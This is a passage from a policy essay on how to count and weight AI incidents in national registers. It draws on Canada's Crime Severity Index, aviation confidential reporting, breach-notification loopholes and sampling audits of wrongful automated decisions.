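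The form in *Open Problems* handles dates best of the three. It has separate fields for when an incident began, when someone detected it and when it ended, and the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels would suit the number of victims, which a company may not know for months. But the form defines the end as when the system works normally again. In the benefits example, engineers might correct the software in March while claimants waited until August for their money. The identifier links a first report to later ones, but authorities in different countries would still need to share it.

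A country could adopt the OECD framework and fill most of these gaps without writing a new form. Perset and colleagues expect some reporting systems to make more criteria mandatory. The obvious choices are the date, the country and the number of people harmed, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. A country using the framework would also have to add an identifier, the provider's home country and a box for near misses.

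### Weighting incidents by severity

Counting victims still gives the same weight to someone who lost a week's benefits and someone who died. In 2004, Canadian police chiefs raised a similar complaint about the crime rate. Minor theft and mischief made up about 40% of recorded crime, so the rate could fall even if murders and break-ins increased. Statistics Canada's *The Crime Severity Index* describes the measure introduced in response in 2009, which gives more weight to serious crimes.

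The weights come from the courts:

**weight = share of convicted people sent to prison × average prison sentence in days**

Statisticians multiply the number of crimes of each type by its weight, add up the results and divide by the population. They then scale the answer so that Canada in 2006 equals 100:

**index = 100 × (sum of weight × number of crimes ÷ population) ÷ (the same figure for Canada in 2006)**

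A guide for users, *Crime Severity Index* (2023), works through two offences.

| | Sent to prison | Average sentence | Weight | Crimes | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 72.9% | 640 days | 466 | 21,826 | 10,170,916 |
| Disturbing the peace | 42.9% | 28 days | 12 | 104,733 | 1,256,796 |

Police recorded almost five times as many disturbances as robberies, but the robberies contribute eight times as much to the index.

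The index can show changes that a plain count does not. Between 1999 and 2002 Canada's crime rate hardly moved, while the index fell by 6% because there were fewer break-ins and robberies. Between 2004 and 2006 the violent crime rate fell slightly, but the index for violent crime rose by 4%. Minor assaults became less common, while attempted murders increased by 22% and robberies by 10%.

Weighting also reduces the effect of inconsistent recording, because the public and the police are least consistent about minor offences. This would help with AI incidents if one country recorded every trivial malfunction and another recorded only injuries.

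Statistics Canada updates the weights every five years and applies linking factors to the later figures so that the update doesn't break the series. For example, if a parallel run gave an index of 100 for one year under the old weights and 105 under the new ones, multiplying later figures by 100/105 would join the two series.

The weights are open to criticism. Judges punish repeat offenders more heavily, so a sentence reflects the offender's past as well as the crime. The court data also do not reliably include time spent in jail before trial, and Statistics Canada treats a life sentence as 25 years. It considered basing the weights on public opinion, financial cost or maximum penalties, but chose sentences because it wanted an objective measure that it could update easily.

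Towns have objected more loudly to the rankings. In *Understanding and using the police-reported Crime Severity Index*, Moreau gives murder a weight of over 8,200 and property theft a weight of 29, so one murder counts as much as about 280 thefts. One murder in a town of 15,000 raises the index as much as 100 murders would in a city of 1.5 million. North Battleford, a Saskatchewan town of about 15,000, topped the national list for years. Its mayor told CTV News, in *How a Sask. city changed the way the Crime Severity Index is reported*, that the ranking put off doctors and teachers.

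The City of North Battleford's *Leaders from 11 Western Canadian cities issue formal request to Statistics Canada* also reports the leaders' complaints that the rankings encouraged hostility towards Indigenous people and that the figures were inaccurate for towns whose populations fluctuate greatly. If thousands of visitors come to a town to shop or work, the index counts crimes against them but divides by a population that excludes them. Dividing AI incidents by a country's population would cause the same kind of error, because it ignores how much people use AI.

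Statistics Canada agreed in 2024 to stop ranking towns. Boily argues in *From Ideal to Reality* that the index was meant to follow one place over time. This is only partly right, because Statistics Canada's original description also lists comparing places as one of its purposes. The rankings were a predictable use of the index, and anyone who publishes a severity score for AI incidents should expect it to be used for rankings too.

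An AI index would also need another source of weights, such as financial cost, because most AI incidents do not lead to prison sentences. *crime severity -> crime severities*, an essay on the Canadian index, asks whether economic weights would give more prominence to damaging crimes that courts seldom punish, such as market manipulation. They probably would, but they would also give more weight to the losses of the rich. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions a scam that used AI to steal $25.6 million. If each of the 4,000 claimants lost $2,000, their losses would total $8 million, less than a third as much.

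Weights based on opinion have a different weakness, because small disagreements about values can reverse a ranking. Suppose a wrongful refusal has a weight of 1 and a death has a weight of 1,000. The benefits fault scores 6,000 and ranks above a crash that kills five people, which scores 5,000. If a death has a weight of 10,000 instead, the benefits fault scores 24,000 and the crash ranks higher, with 50,000.

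A severity index could still help show whether incidents in one country are becoming more serious, provided the register publishes the weights and the plain counts beside it. It is too early to fix the weights. Dixon and Frase leave the design of a severity scale to later research, but they list facts that any scale would need, such as how long the harm lasted and whether anyone can undo it. Registers can start recording those facts now.

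### What the rules would cost

There is no good estimate of what these rules would cost. Most of the extra fields should cost little to fill in, since a company that reports an incident usually knows when and where it happened. Audits are more expensive, but they can use samples. HMIC needed fewer than 7,000 reports to estimate the share of crimes that police across England and Wales had failed to record.

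A single reporting desk would save companies some work. The US Coast Guard runs a centre that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the agencies responsible. A similar desk for AI could give each report the shared identifier and send it to several authorities.

The workload is a much better argument against Dixon and Frase's recommendation that companies be made to report every near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate, from research on medical errors, that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a country with 1,000 harmful AI events would receive up to 300,000 reports of near misses, more than officials could read. Voluntary reports, or compulsory reports of only the most serious near misses, would be more useful.

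### Categories that go out of date

AI changes faster than crimes such as burglary, so a list of incident categories can become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification by technology made before the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". Constantly revising the categories would keep them current but make it impossible to compare years.

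The main categories should be based on harm, which changes more slowly than technology. Death, financial loss and discrimination existed before chatbots and will still be useful categories when chatbots are obsolete. A separate field can record the type of system, with options that change as often as necessary.

Some harms are new, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon recommend collecting both structured and unstructured data, which in practice means fixed categories and free text. An analyst can use the free text to apply a new category to old cases, but only if it contains the relevant facts. If nobody noted how often a teenager talked to a chatbot, an analyst can't apply a later category for dependence to that case.

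### Reports meant for learning

Many safety experts want incident reports mainly so that engineers can learn from them, and counting can interfere with that. The best-known example of reporting for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million confidential reports about American aviation since 1975. NASA runs it because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names from the reports, and with some exceptions, the regulator can't use them to punish anyone.

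The regulator, the FAA, warns that these reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Reporting depends on whether people have heard of the scheme, how motivated they are and how serious they think the incident was. CSET found in 2024 that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had also missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

The warning is a good reason not to publish trends from confidential reports, but counting can still be useful. American aviation also has a system for reporting collisions with birds, which draws on many sources and covers most collisions. The two systems have different purposes, and both work well for them.

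AI incident reporting needs the same separation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine industries and found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not report freely. A government could require reports of serious harm and count them, and let a separate body with no power to punish collect confidential accounts of everything else. A company would still have to report a death under the mandatory system even if one of its engineers had already described it to the separate body.

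A confidential scheme may also attract few reports. When American railways copied the aviation model, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. A shortage of reports would seriously limit what people could learn from the scheme, but it would not affect the official count.

### Companies that want a low total

If a regulator publishes each company's total, companies will want it to be low. American data breach laws show how they might keep it low. Some states exempted encrypted data from the duty to notify, because thieves can't normally read it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites research finding that companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches, perhaps because companies took more care once they had to report.

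Vague thresholds are just as easy to exploit. When the American road safety agency did not clearly specify which defect documents car makers had to hand over, some makers denied that a problem concerned safety. One of them later recalled its cars for that problem. A duty to report should therefore depend on facts outsiders can check, such as a death or the number of wrongful decisions, and as little as possible on the company's opinion of its own product.

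If one fault counts as one event, a company with 50 unrelated failures might claim that they all came from the same bug, which would reduce its total from 50 to one. Publishing the number of victims removes most of the benefit of such a claim, because that number would not change. Auditors could also ask for evidence of a common cause before allowing a company to count several failures as one event.

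Regulators may want low totals too, since many reports can make it look as if they have failed. An independent body should therefore run the audits. It should publish each company's estimated recording share next to its total, so that a company that reports 90% of its incidents does not look worse than one that reports 10%.

### Where AI differs from crime

Police mostly record what other people have done, while AI providers report on themselves. The only record of an incident may be a log the provider owns, so audits would work only if the law required providers to keep such logs and let auditors read them.

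This creates a privacy problem that burglary statistics do not have, because the logs may contain people's most private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover personal details even from anonymised data. Auditors should read small random samples under strict rules, even though smaller samples make their estimates less precise.

A single fault in a popular AI system can harm millions of people, far more than one burglar can. Suppose a country has 50 events in a year, with 20 victims each. The next year it has 49 events of the same size and one that exposes the medical records of a million people. The number of events has not changed, but the number of victims has risen from 1,000 to 1,000,980. Neither total describes the second year well. A register could add a table of events by size, which would show one very large failure in an otherwise ordinary year.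 It should not copy the cap that victim surveys place on repeated crimes, because a cap would remove the event that matters most.

The crime analogy is weakest when victims do not know that anything has happened. Victim surveys miss these people, so auditors have to check the decisions instead. Suppose the benefits system has refused 40,000 claims and nobody has yet noticed the fault. Auditors re-examine 1,000 refusals chosen at random and find that 100 were wrong. That suggests about 4,000 wrongful refusals in total, with a margin of error of roughly 700 either way.

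This method needs a correct answer to check against. Benefits law usually provides one, because auditors can apply the rules to each claim and see who qualified. But if a system sorts job applications, two careful auditors may disagree about who deserved an interview. They could still compare how often the system rejected equally qualified men and women, and estimate how many women it wrongly rejected, though they couldn't identify which women those were.
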